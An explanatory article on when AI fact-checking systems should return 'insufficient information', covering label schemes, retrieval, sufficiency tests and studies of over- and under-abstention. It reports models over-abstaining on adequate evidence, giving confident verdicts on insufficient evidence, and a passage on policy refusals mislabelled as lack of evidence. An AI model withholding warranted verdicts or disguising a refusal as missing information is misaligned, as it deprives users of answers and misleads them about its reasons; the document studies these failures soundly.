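# When AI Fact-Checkers and Other Verdict Systems Should Answer "Insufficient Information"

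## What AI verdict systems do and what "insufficient information" can mean

An AI verdict system is a program that judges a factual claim against evidence. It takes a sentence such as "Unemployment fell last year", searches for relevant documents, and returns a label, a short explanation and a list of sources. Researchers usually call the task automated fact-checking. The intended users are journalists, moderators and professional fact-checkers, who cannot examine every claim by hand, and more recently chatbot developers, who want to check their own models' output. In current systems, a large language model does most of the judging.

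A system gives a decisive verdict when it commits to an answer, such as "supported" or "refuted", and abstains when it withholds one. An insufficient-information verdict is an abstention made because the system's evidence does not settle the claim, with a label such as "not enough information" or "not enough evidence". Evidence is sufficient when a competent reader could use it to settle the claim without already knowing the answer. A system over-abstains when it withholds a decisive verdict even though its evidence is sufficient, and under-abstains when it gives one on insufficient evidence.

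Developers use one label for several problems besides thin evidence. A system can return "not enough information" because its search failed, its sources conflict, the claim was badly worded, or code overrode the model's answer.

### From claim to verdict

In an invented example, a search on the claim "The new bus lanes cut journey times by 20 per cent" turns up three documents. One is a press release from the bus operator reporting a 20 per cent cut on one route. Another is a city council count showing an 8 per cent cut across all routes. The third is a local news item that repeats the press release.

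Someone must state a claim precisely before it can be checked properly. The bus claim, for example, needs a city, routes and a period for comparison. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators first clarified the wording and split compound sentences into parts. They specified that "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" was about Nigeria, because the speaker was running for president there. In newer systems, the model does the splitting. In the pipeline of *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the language model breaks a complex claim into sub-claims and then plans the search around them. The bus claim has at least two parts, because "cut" means both that the change happened and that the lanes caused it. None of the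 three documents deals with the cause.

The next step is retrieval, which can be sparse or dense. Sparse retrieval ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Dense retrieval converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how close their lists are to the query's, so it can find a passage that makes the same point in different words. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested both methods and a hybrid that merges the two rankings, with at most 40 candidates per search. Some of their set-ups search only once, while in others the model uses the first results to request more.

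Forty passages are usually too many, so the program selects an evidence packet, the set of passages the model will read. Pavlíček and colleagues limit the packet to eight passages and 16,000 characters in total. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes a system that won an open competition for fact-checking programs. It also retrieves 40 chunks of text but keeps ten, chosen partly for being unlike one another. This variety is useful for the bus claim because the news item closely resembles the press release, and a packet chosen only for similarity to the claim might include both but leave out the council's count.

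The judge is the language model that reads the claim and the packet and proposes the verdict. Ullrich and Drchal use a 14-billion-parameter model that does this in a single call. It writes up to ten questions about the claim, answers each from a numbered source, and then rates all four possible labels from 1 to 5. The label with the highest rating becomes the verdict. The model doesn't separately assess whether the evidence suffices; "not enough evidence" is just one of the labels it rates. Pavlíček and colleagues require their judge to give a verdict, state for each passage whether it supports or refutes the claim and how confidently, list the passages it relies on, and estimate how much of the claim they cover.

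A system's confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that it attaches to its verdict. Calibration is how closely these numbers match the share of verdicts that are correct. Coverage is the share of claims that get a decisive verdict, and selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are correct.

Some systems then check the verdict against fixed rules. In the design of Pavlíček and colleagues, a "supported" or "refuted" verdict stands only if the judge has marked at least one passage as supporting or refuting the claim, in line with the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For a "supported" verdict, the judge must also report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. These rules guard against verdicts that lack evidence, but on claims from AVeriTeC they lowered the accuracy of the simplest set-up by six points, to 65.0 per cent.

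The last step is to write the explanation with its references. CheckThat!, a yearly series of competitions in this field, used to end with a brief explanation of the verdict, and in 2026 it added the full article that a fact-checker would publish. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry that gives a small language model the original fact-checker's verdict and has it write an article supporting that verdict, with a separate step that tidies the citations. This is a reasonable way to get a coherent article, but the article will support whatever verdict the model is given, so fluent writing is no evidence that the verdict is right. Readers can test citation support, which is whether a cited passage establishes the statement it is cited for. The news item about the buses would fail that test if it were cited for a 20 per cent cut across the city.

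### Three labels or four

Most research on the subject uses one of two label sets. The older comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), for which annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. Other annotators then marked each claim as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, asking whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe the claim, or stronger reason to disbelieve it. They used NotEnoughInfo for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute, because the claims were too general or too specific. *FEVER* avoids the words "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting. Its labels therefore describe a claim only in relation to Wikipedia.

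AVeriTeC has four labels. "Supported" and "refuted" mean much the same as they do in three-label systems. "Not enough evidence" applies when the sources argue that proper evidence cannot be found, or when they leave some aspect of the claim neither supported nor refuted. The fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are true but misleading. The annotators' guidelines give the example of saying that Alice has never lost an election when she has only ever run unopposed. When a claim's parts are too entangled to split, Schlichtkrull and colleagues label the whole claim "refuted" if any part is refuted, and "not enough evidence" if one part is supported and another is unsettled.

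The bus claim gets different verdicts under the two schemes. The council's count refutes it if it means all routes, but the operator's statement supports it if it means at least one route. An AVeriTeC annotator could label it cherry-picking, because it presents a figure that is true of one route as if it held for the whole city. FEVER has no such label. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran their judge on FEVER claims, they converted every "conflicting evidence" reply into "not enough information", so a judge that had read the bus packet correctly would have been recorded as lacking information.

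The datasets also differ in how often abstention is the right answer. In FEVER's development and test sets, each of the three labels applies to a third of the claims. In AVeriTeC's test set, 6.2 per cent of claims are labelled "not enough evidence" and 62.0 per cent "refuted", since journalists mostly choose false or misleading claims to check. A system that never abstained could still label up to two thirds of the claims correctly on FEVER and about 94 per cent on AVeriTeC, so high accuracy on AVeriTeC doesn't show that a system can abstain.

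### Seven reasons for withholding a verdict

The reasons deserve separate names because they call for different remedies.

| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence does not exist | Nobody timed the buses before the lanes opened | Nothing, or a new measurement if one is still possible |
| It exists, but the search missed it | The council's count sits in an annex that the search never returned | A better search |
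| It is incomplete | The packet has journey times after the opening and none from before | The missing document |
| It conflicts | Operator and council timed the same routes in the same month and got 20 and 8 per cent | Knowing how each of them measured |
| The claim is ambiguous | The claim does not specify one route or all routes | A clearer claim |
| The claim is an opinion or a prediction | "The bus lanes were worth the money"; "journey times will fall again next year" | For the opinion, no evidence; for the prediction, waiting |
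| The model is unsure how to read adequate evidence | The council lists times in minutes, and the model does not work out the percentage | A better judge, or a person |

A verdict system cannot distinguish evidence that does not exist from evidence that its search missed, because either way it retrieves nothing useful. Searches often miss evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues checked 20 claims by hand and found that their own search, using the claim and model-generated questions, returned useful evidence for nine. With questions written by human annotators, the search would have found the right evidence for 16. That was a 2023 system with small models, but finding evidence is still difficult. When Pavlíček and colleagues moved their claims from small collections of relevant passages to the full collections, some twenty million Wikipedia passages in one case, the accuracy of a single hybrid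 search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of their more elaborate search procedures recovered the loss.

Incomplete evidence can mislead because it looks relevant. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. To settle it, a judge needs passages showing that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is in France. The last passage shares almost no words with the claim, so a search may well miss it. Searching again can even make the evidence worse, because the evidence packet has a fixed size and a new passage may push out one that the judge needed.

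Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) argue in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that "not enough information" describes a claim together with a set of evidence, never the claim alone. They note that some dataset builders create insufficient sets with an empty marker or a passage on an unrelated subject, while others use a near-miss with many words in common, a sentence from the right document that proves nothing, or a chain of evidence with one link removed. Qiu and colleagues trained a small classifier on scientific claims where the insufficient examples were all empty markers. It recognised every empty marker but none of 54 cases in which people had confirmed that the evidence was related but insufficient. A version trained on unrelated passages recognised 22 per cent of the 54 cases and labelled 57 per cent as supported. Training a classifier to spot empty evidence evidently does not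 teach it to spot related but insufficient evidence, which is what a working search engine mostly returns.

*CoVer* (2026) separates two forms of conflict. Sources may contradict each other on a single fact, or they may agree while parts of the claim get different verdicts, as when a speaker quotes a figure correctly but gives it a false cause. Neither is a shortage of information, though *CoVer* uses only the three FEVER-style labels, which don't include one for conflict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) separates conflict from missing information in its instructions to the judge. The judge should answer "not enough info" when material evidence is absent or insufficient, and "conflicting" when evidence both supports and refutes the claim or when the claim holds only if context is left out. One example of such context is that a figure that is low this year shows the same seasonal dip every year.

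When a claim is ambiguous or an opinion, the problem is in the claim itself. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) treats a claim as checkable only if it identifies everything it refers to ("the war" fails if several wars are possible) and is not subjective. The test allows evaluative words if they rest on something measurable, and it allows conditional claims of the form "if X happened, Y would follow". Dataset builders mostly discard claims that can't be checked. Thorne and colleagues excluded 6.63 per cent of their claims as too vague, including "Sons of Anarchy premiered", and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded opinions and predictions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) instead has separate labels for them, "Unevaluable" for opinions and other statements that cannot be true or false, and "Unclear" for claims that annotators cannot interpret.

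The public will not filter their questions this way, so benchmark scores give little idea of how a system handles such claims in use. The instructions Ullrich and Drchal give their model illustrate the gap. The researchers ask it to find out whether a statement is true, false, uncertain or a matter of opinion, but then offer it the four AVeriTeC labels, none of which is for opinions.

The remaining case is a model that has the evidence it needs and still abstains. This is hard to detect from outside without knowing that the packet was complete. Pavlíček and colleagues could know this because they checked 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC against small stores of the passages that human annotators had used. Among claims with a decisive reference label, the simplest hybrid system marked 34 as "not enough information", and for 33 of those the packet contained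 the complete evidence. The judge itself abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18 it reached a decisive verdict, but the checking rules rejected it.

These proportions will not hold everywhere, because the set-up made the evidence unusually easy to find and the main judge was a fairly small model, with 9 billion parameters. When ten judges from eight model families read identical packets, they also abstained, and the rules discarded some of their verdicts, but nobody checked whether those packets contained sufficient evidence. Even so, the count is a reason not to assume that "not enough information" describes the evidence.

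### Policy refusals and technical failures

Some abstentions have nothing to do with evidence. *Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer and groups the reasons for it into three categories: the query (for example, it is ambiguous or nobody could know the answer), the model's knowledge (the model is likely to be wrong), and human values. In the survey's formal version, each category gets a score between 0 and 1, and the system abstains fully if any score is zero. This definition suits a general chatbot but is too broad for a verdict system, because the outcome doesn't show which score was zero.

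A policy refusal is an abstention based on values, in which the system declines because its developers class the request as harmful or disallowed. For example, it may decline to check a claim about the lethal dose of a common medicine even when a pharmacology handbook gives the answer. Whether or not that refusal is justified, the label "insufficient information" would be false and would mislead readers into thinking the question is open.

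Technical failures are the other group to keep separate. A search may time out, or the model may return a reply that the program cannot parse. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a subtler failure. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that contradicts this. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The checking rule found no supporting passage behind that verdict and replaced it with "not enough information". The system therefore abstained because of a wrong entry, even though it had the evidence it needed and had read it correctly. The rule did prevent a false "supported" verdict, but an error message would have been more accurate than a verdict about the evidence.

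### When finding nothing counts against a claim

"We found no evidence that the lanes cut journey times by 20 per cent" and "we found evidence that they did not" are different findings, but people and models easily mistake the first for the second. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has a language model write an encyclopedia and then checks the articles, addresses this with a strict rule in the judge's instructions. The judge may answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim says 1850. If the evidence does not mention the matter, the judge must always answer "insufficient". Without this rule, a judge treats a lack of evidence as contradiction and overcounts false statements.

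Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that many human fact-checking agencies, by contrast, rate a claim as refuted when nobody can produce support for it. They told their own annotators to label such claims "not enough evidence" unless the evidence made the claim very unlikely.

One claim was that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the first nationwide curfew since independence. An annotator who finds no earlier curfew should still choose "not enough evidence", because an old curfew might never have been recorded online. Another claim was that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic. The annotator found no such announcement. That would have counted as refutation if the same government body's other announcements had been available to read, but the official channels did not publish in English, so the annotator could have missed it. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian",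 the annotator may choose "refuted", because the many available sources about her all point to Colombia and Spain, and a Canadian connection would almost certainly have been noticed.

These cases differ in how likely the search was to find something if the claim were true. Call that chance *d*, and assume for simplicity that a false claim leaves no supporting record. An empty search then multiplies the odds on the claim by 1 − *d*. If the claim began at even odds, an empty search with *d* = 0.95 lowers its probability to about 5 per cent, and most people would call the claim refuted. With *d* = 0.2, the probability falls only to 44 per cent, so the searcher has learnt almost nothing.

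The chance *d* is the chance that a true claim would have left a record, times the chance that the search finds a record that exists. Automated systems are weak on the second factor. If the nine successes in 20 from AVeriTeC are a rough guide, then even for a claim that would certainly have left a record if true, an empty search would lower the probability that it is true only from 50 per cent to about 35 per cent. With the human-written questions, which had 16 successes in 20, the probability would fall to about 17 per cent. Twenty cases are too few to rely on, but they do show that a single automatic search that finds nothing rarely justifies "refuted".

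A careful searcher can raise *d* and show that it is high. To check a false claim that India's central bank had banned one banknote and introduced another, the annotator first established that the bank posts all its official announcements on its website, then looked there for this one. For a quotation that nobody can trace, the guidelines call for proof that other remarks by the same person are easy to find, if possible on the same topic. Missing evidence counts against a claim only after a check like this. In the bus example, if the council published a review of every road scheme and its review of the bus lanes recorded no time saving, that omission would weigh against the claim, unlike the absence of any figure from three documents that happened to come up.

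Compared with these cases, the rule in *LLMpedia* looks safe but rather blunt. It protects true but obscure statements, which matters in an encyclopedia full of minor subjects. But pure inventions also get the mild verdict "insufficient", because nobody publishes a denial of a claim that nobody else has made.

### How firm the reference labels are

Researchers count over-abstentions and under-abstentions by comparing the system's label with a reference label that people assigned. The guidance for FEVER also uses "Shakira is Canadian" as an example and labels it NotEnoughInfo. Thorne and colleagues argue that a sentence calling her a Colombian singer does not rule out Canadian citizenship, since people can hold two citizenships, and that annotators should not use their own knowledge. They would require explicit evidence to refute the claim, such as a report that Canada had refused her citizenship.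 A system that answers "refuted" therefore commits an under-abstention on FEVER, while one that answers "not enough" commits an over-abstention on AVeriTeC. Andreas Vlachos is an author of both datasets, but their labels deliberately reflect different views of how much a reader may infer.

Thorne and colleagues also advised their annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. These annotators found 72.36 per cent of the evidence found by expert annotators, who searched the whole of Wikipedia with no suggested time limit. Much of what they missed was superfluous. For example, one expert added 34 sentences as evidence that Akshay Kumar is an actor. When the researchers checked 227 examples themselves, they found only four wrong labels. But in 21.85 per cent of the 961 errors they examined from their own baseline system, the system had found evidence that the annotators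 had missed. The organisers of the competition that followed, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), had people annotate the new evidence that entrants found and added it to the test set.

*Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first looks in DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and searches the web if it finds too little there. The system kept finding evidence for claims that FEVER labels NotEnoughInfo. The researchers randomly sampled 150 of these claims and asked two graduate students and one language model whether the evidence was sufficient for the system's verdict. For over 70 per cent of the claims, at least one of the students said it was.

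Counting every claim for which at least one student accepted the evidence is generous. The students agreed on 70.7 per cent of the claims, and their agreement corrected for chance was a modest 0.385 (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give). Those two figures imply that both students accepted the evidence for about 46 per cent of the claims, or 69 of the 150, which is still a large number for claims that supposedly can't be settled.

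This percentage does not show that FEVER's labels are wrong at a similar rate. Kolli and colleagues sampled only claims for which their system had already found something, so the percentage does not apply to NotEnoughInfo claims in general. Their evidence came from DBpedia and the present-day web, while FEVER's annotators used Wikipedia as it stood in June 2017. A claim can lack evidence in that version of Wikipedia but have plenty in the other sources, so both labels can be right. The instructions for the web stage also allowed the model to answer only "supported" or "refuted", so it could not report that its snippets were inconclusive.

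It is hard to accept Kolli and colleagues' conclusion that they were justified in leaving NotEnoughInfo claims out of their main comparisons. Their system's accuracy on FEVER was 93.1 per cent without those claims and 70.2 per cent with them, and they acknowledge that it has no proper way to signal that evidence is missing. The study does establish that a "not enough information" label goes out of date, and that two trained readers with the same evidence will often disagree about whether it is enough.

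Other audits found similar problems. Qiu and colleagues had people review 250 examples meant to be difficult cases of insufficient evidence, and 10.8 per cent were invalid because the evidence supported or refuted the claim, or because the example was ambiguous or unusable. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used automatic screening followed by human review on several fact-checking benchmarks and found 117 examples with the wrong label and 159 whose correct label was debatable.

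AVeriTeC checked each verdict by having a new annotator, who had not seen the fact-checking article, reach a verdict from the collected questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new people repeated the work, which happened for about a quarter of the claims. When 100 claims were later annotated a second time, agreement on the verdict was 0.619 on a chance-corrected scale, which is respectable for this kind of task but well short of unanimity. The dataset excludes claims on which annotators still disagreed after the second round. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes many of the borderline cases in which the choice between a verdict and an abstention is hardest.

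## When the evidence is enough for a verdict

FEVER and AVeriTeC label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" differently because they allow different inferences, so a definition of sufficient evidence must specify which inferences it allows.

### A definition of sufficiency

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficient evidence for question answering, where a model receives a question and retrieved text, called the context. The context is sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place. Contexts that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can use it on questions that no one has answered yet.

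Claims need a stricter test. The only decisive answers to a claim are "supported" and "refuted", and both are always the right kind of answer, so a test of plausibility alone rules out nothing. Under a workable test, an evidence packet is sufficient for a claim if a competent reader, using only the packet and a stated set of permitted inferences, would be justified in giving one decisive verdict and not the other. These inferences can normally draw on the meanings of words, arithmetic and general knowledge of how the world works. They exclude prior knowledge of the matter in dispute.

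It is hard to judge whether evidence is sufficient without general knowledge, as two examples from Joren and colleagues show. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. If the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, it becomes sufficient, and the reader needs only logic to work out the answer. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali takes the train from Paris to Marseille settles it, but only for a reader who knows that no train runs from Texas to France.

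Many claims have several parts, and each needs its own evidence. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split a scientific claim into minimal conditions and check each one against the evidence before deciding whether to support, refute or abstain. Supporting a claim this way requires evidence for every condition, but evidence against one is enough to refute it. To support the claim that new bus lanes cut journey times by 20 per cent, the evidence must cover the size of the cut, the routes and the cause. A reliable measurement showing a cut of 8 per cent across the same routes would refute the claim, even with no evidence about the cause.

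Ambiguous wording makes it harder to judge whether evidence is sufficient. Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?" if it states that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball, because it answers the question for either Mia. A chatbot can give both answers, but if a verdict system must print one label, its evidence is sufficient only after someone has decided what the claim means.

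### Relevance, truth, confidence and memory

Relevant evidence is about the same subject as the claim, but it may not be enough to show whether the claim is true. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026), a study of fact-checking for short videos, gives the example of genuine flood footage posted with the wrong city and year. Every frame is relevant, but none establishes where or when the flood happened, which a single news report with a date and a place could do.

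Evidence can also be sufficient without being true. Joren and colleagues deliberately use a definition under which a context can be sufficient even when the answer in it is wrong. If the council miscounted its buses, a packet containing only the council's figures is sufficient for a false verdict. Checking for sufficiency therefore can't replace judging whether the sources are reliable.

A model can be confident even when the evidence does not settle the claim. Chen and colleagues had a model choose its own evidence and give a verdict in one pass. Human annotators had found the evidence insufficient for 59 of the 195 videos, but the model gave decisive verdicts on 56 of those.

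Memory is the hardest of the four to separate from sufficiency. Language models learn many facts in training, so a model acting as a judge can give the right verdict even when the evidence it was given doesn't support it. A benchmark that scores only the verdict will count this as a success, even though the evidence may have played no part.

### Hard cases

**Arithmetic on two sources.** Suppose a claim gives a percentage, and one source gives the part while another gives the whole. No passage states the percentage, but most people would let a reader calculate it from the two numbers. Joren and colleagues instruct the model that rates their contexts to work through any calculation step by step. The small judge tested by Pavlíček and colleagues over-abstained on a claim of this kind, labelled "supported", because it did not compute the share from two stated counts. The division is valid only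 if both counts cover the same period and population, so if the sources leave that open, the evidence is insufficient.

Evidence can refute a claim by establishing a property incompatible with it. In the example from *LLMpedia*, two different founding dates exclude each other because a company is founded only once. Other pairs of properties are less clear. One FEVER claim describes *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a horror film, while the evidence describes it as science fiction. The reference label is "refuted", but the judge used by Pavlíček and colleagues abstained because one description does not exclude the other. The abstention is reasonable, since a film can be both. A reader can reach "refuted" only by assuming that a description of this film would have mentioned horror if it applied. Developers can reasonably allow or forbid that assumption, but they should decide which before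 counting errors.

In four AVeriTeC claims, the evidence established that the story began on a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators labelled all four "refuted", but the judge abstained each time because the passages did not discuss the event itself. The annotators' reading seems better here, because a specific event invented by a satirical site's writers could be true only by coincidence. This reasoning does not apply if the packet shows only that a satirical site also ran the story, since the story could have started elsewhere.

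Pavlíček and colleagues used a language model to help sort such cases into types, and nobody independently checked the sorting, so the examples are more useful than the counts of each type.

**Three articles that copy one source** add no evidence beyond that source. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, one report raises the probability of the claim to 80 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to over 98 per cent. Three copies of one report leave it at 80 per cent. The packet is therefore sufficient if the original settles the matter, as an official count might, but not if the original is an inconclusive press release, however many newspapers reprinted it. A judge that counts supporting passages will miss this unless the packet shows where each article got its information.

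### An early test: taking evidence away

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether models detect when evidence is missing. They trained three language models of that period, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on fact-checking datasets. They then took claims that all three models judged correctly, removed a sentence or an optional phrase from the evidence, and ran the models again. One claim was that the film *Colombiana* came out on 1 October 2001. The evidence gives the release date as 1 October 2011, so if the year is removed, the evidence no longer refutes the claim.

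Crowd workers then judged whether the shortened evidence was still enough for a verdict, and were told not to use anything they already knew about the claim. People found this difficult too, and relying on common knowledge and assumptions was among the main problems in the qualifying test. The workers who passed the test agreed well with one another (0.81 on a chance-corrected scale).

The models mostly erred by treating incomplete evidence as sufficient. The workers found that something necessary was missing in 430 of 1,000 cases where all three models had rated the shortened evidence sufficient. They agreed with the models in 972 of another 1,000 cases where all three had rated it insufficient. The models did worst on HoVer, a dataset whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. When Atanasova and colleagues removed a whole sentence from the HoVer evidence and all three models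 still rated it sufficient, the workers disagreed in 156 of 200 cases. The models detected missing dates most often, at 63 per cent, and missing adverbs least often, at 21 per cent.

The researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of cases where all three models treated the evidence as sufficient, where all three treated it as insufficient, and where they disagreed, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. The models were also tiny by present standards. Atanasova and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on patterns in the wording of claims or on facts stored during their original training. Reliance on stored facts is a greater concern for larger models.

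### How larger models handle insufficient context

Joren and colleagues needed a way to label thousands of contexts without paying people to read them all. They first labelled 115 difficult examples by hand, many with passages that named the right person or thing without answering the question. They then tested several automatic raters against those labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human label 93 per cent of the time without seeing the correct answer. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text matched it 81 per cent of the time, but this method requires knowing the answer in advance.

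The table gives results for five models on questions with human labels, as percentages of answers. The groups are small, with roughly 60 questions in the sufficient group and 50 in the other.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
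| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Joren and colleagues conclude that larger models do well when the context is sufficient but often answer wrongly instead of abstaining when it is insufficient. They also conclude that smaller models often err or abstain even with sufficient context. The table only partly supports this. Gemma makes the most errors with sufficient context. But when the context was insufficient, every model abstained at least half the time, and the small Gemini 1.5 Flash gave wrong answers about half as often as the larger Gemini 1.5 model.

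The contrast is clearer on three larger question sets, where the automatic rater supplied the sufficiency labels. With sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered between 67 and 89 per cent of questions correctly, depending on the model and the set. Gemma answered 64 per cent correctly on one set and under 30 per cent on the other two. Retrieval also made the larger models abstain less often. Claude abstained on 84.1 per cent of questions without retrieved text and 52 per cent with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent. Some of that drop is welcome, because the text often contained the answer, but the models also gave wrong answers to questions on which they had previously abstained. All of these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

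On the same three sets, the larger models answered 33 to 61 per cent of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to facts the models had learnt in training, but they also found other causes. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. Sometimes the context supplied one of the facts needed and the model filled in the rest, and sometimes the automatic rater was wrong.

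A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose all those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct with a yes-or-no sufficiency label from a separate, cheaper rater. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to learn from past answers how much weight to give each signal when predicting errors. The system abstained when the combined score fell below a chosen threshold.

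This raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 per cent compared with using confidence alone. The gain was largest for Gemma at the strictest thresholds on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. On another set, MuSiQue, Gemma showed no gain because the statistical model gave the sufficiency label no weight. The gains elsewhere are good evidence that confidence and sufficiency are different things, since the label would not have helped if it only duplicated the confidence signal.

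### More passages, fewer correct abstentions

A larger collection of documents may contain more useful evidence, but it also contains more text that is merely related to the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues first checked their Wikipedia claims against small stores, with 46 passages for FEVER and 52 for FEVER 2.0, and then against the full collection. They kept the judge and the size of the evidence packet the same. Accuracy dropped with the full collection, almost entirely on claims labelled "not enough information".

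Using the full collection instead of the small one made almost no difference on claims that the evidence could settle. The simplest hybrid system gave the right verdict on 57 of 66 of these claims in FEVER with the small collection and 56 with the full one. In FEVER 2.0, it got 44 of 62 right with the small collection and 45 with the full one. But on claims labelled "not enough information", its correct answers fell from 24 to 6 of 34 in FEVER and from 25 to 8 of 31 in FEVER 2.0. Of its 51 errors on these claims with the full collection, 48 were decisive verdicts and three were technical failures.

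The most likely explanation is that related but indecisive passages led the judge to give a verdict. Results with the small stores had already suggested this. For 39 of the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", the stores held nothing on the subject, and the system was right on 38. For the other 26, they held sentences that annotators had used for a closely related claim, and the system was right on only 11. Abstaining is easy when the packet is empty, so tests with small stores overstate a system's ability to abstain.

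Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages supported the new decisive verdicts. Some of these verdicts may be correct, because FEVER's annotators missed evidence. The experiment also used a single small model and the same claims the researchers had used while developing their system, and many FEVER claims are variants of one another.

Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the falls of 18 and 17. A repeat run with the full collection changed whether the verdict was correct on at most nine claims per dataset. The researchers also ran 714 previously unused Wikipedia claims against the full collection. The system correctly abstained on 67 of the 238 labelled "not enough information", so the low rate does not come from reusing old claims. The researchers did not run these claims against the small store, so the results can't confirm the size of the fall.

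### Searching until the evidence is enough

If irrelevant and repetitive passages cause trouble, a system could try to give its judge only the evidence the verdict needs. In *MiniVer-V*, Chen and colleagues try to do this by looking for a minimal sufficient set, which is a set of evidence that supports a verdict but would no longer support it if any piece were removed. Their 195 videos come with 5,510 pieces of evidence, including frame descriptions, speech transcripts and web search results.

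A language model first rates how relevant each piece of evidence is to the claim. The system assembles up to ten candidates, with at least two from the video and three from the web, and adds them to an empty set one at a time, most relevant first. After each addition, it asks the model whether a rational fact-checker could confidently reach a verdict from this evidence alone. The search stops when the model answers yes with a confidence of at least 0.8. If the candidates run out first, the system answers "insufficient". Otherwise, it tries removing each piece in turn and discards it if the remaining evidence is still enough for a verdict. If the set contained three copies of one article, this step should remove two.

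With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, the method used an average of 4.5 pieces of evidence per video and scored 0.510 on a 0-to-1 measure that weights the three verdicts equally. When the judge received nearly all the evidence, an average of 27.7 pieces, the score was 0.518, which is not a meaningful difference. The rule about running out of candidates mattered most for the 59 videos with insufficient evidence, of which the system recognised 23 with the rule and 12 without it.

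It still gave a decisive verdict on the other 36, usually after accepting a small set of evidence as sufficient too early. It also abstained on 38 claims that the annotators considered settled, and for 22 of them it had run out of candidate evidence. The candidate pool holds at most ten pieces, while the average video has 28, so the system can run out of candidates before it has seen all the evidence.

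A simpler method did about as well. Chen and colleagues gave the judge nearly all the evidence and changed any verdict with a confidence below 0.8 to "insufficient", which scored 0.525. The search also uses the model's stated confidence to decide when to stop, which helps explain the similar result, but a model can be confident even when the evidence is insufficient. The quality of this self-assessment varies between models. GPT-5.5 gave similar results to Claude, but Qwen2.5-72B stopped after a single piece of evidence on 60 per cent of the videos and scored well below what it achieved with the full evidence. The advantage of the search is that it produces a short list of evidence that a person can inspect.

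### When the model is right but the packet is not enough

Researchers disagree about how to count a correct verdict that the packet does not support. Joren and colleagues count it as a success. Their ideal system answers correctly whenever the context and the model's stored knowledge are together enough, and abstains otherwise. This makes sense for a general assistant, whose users mostly want the right answer.

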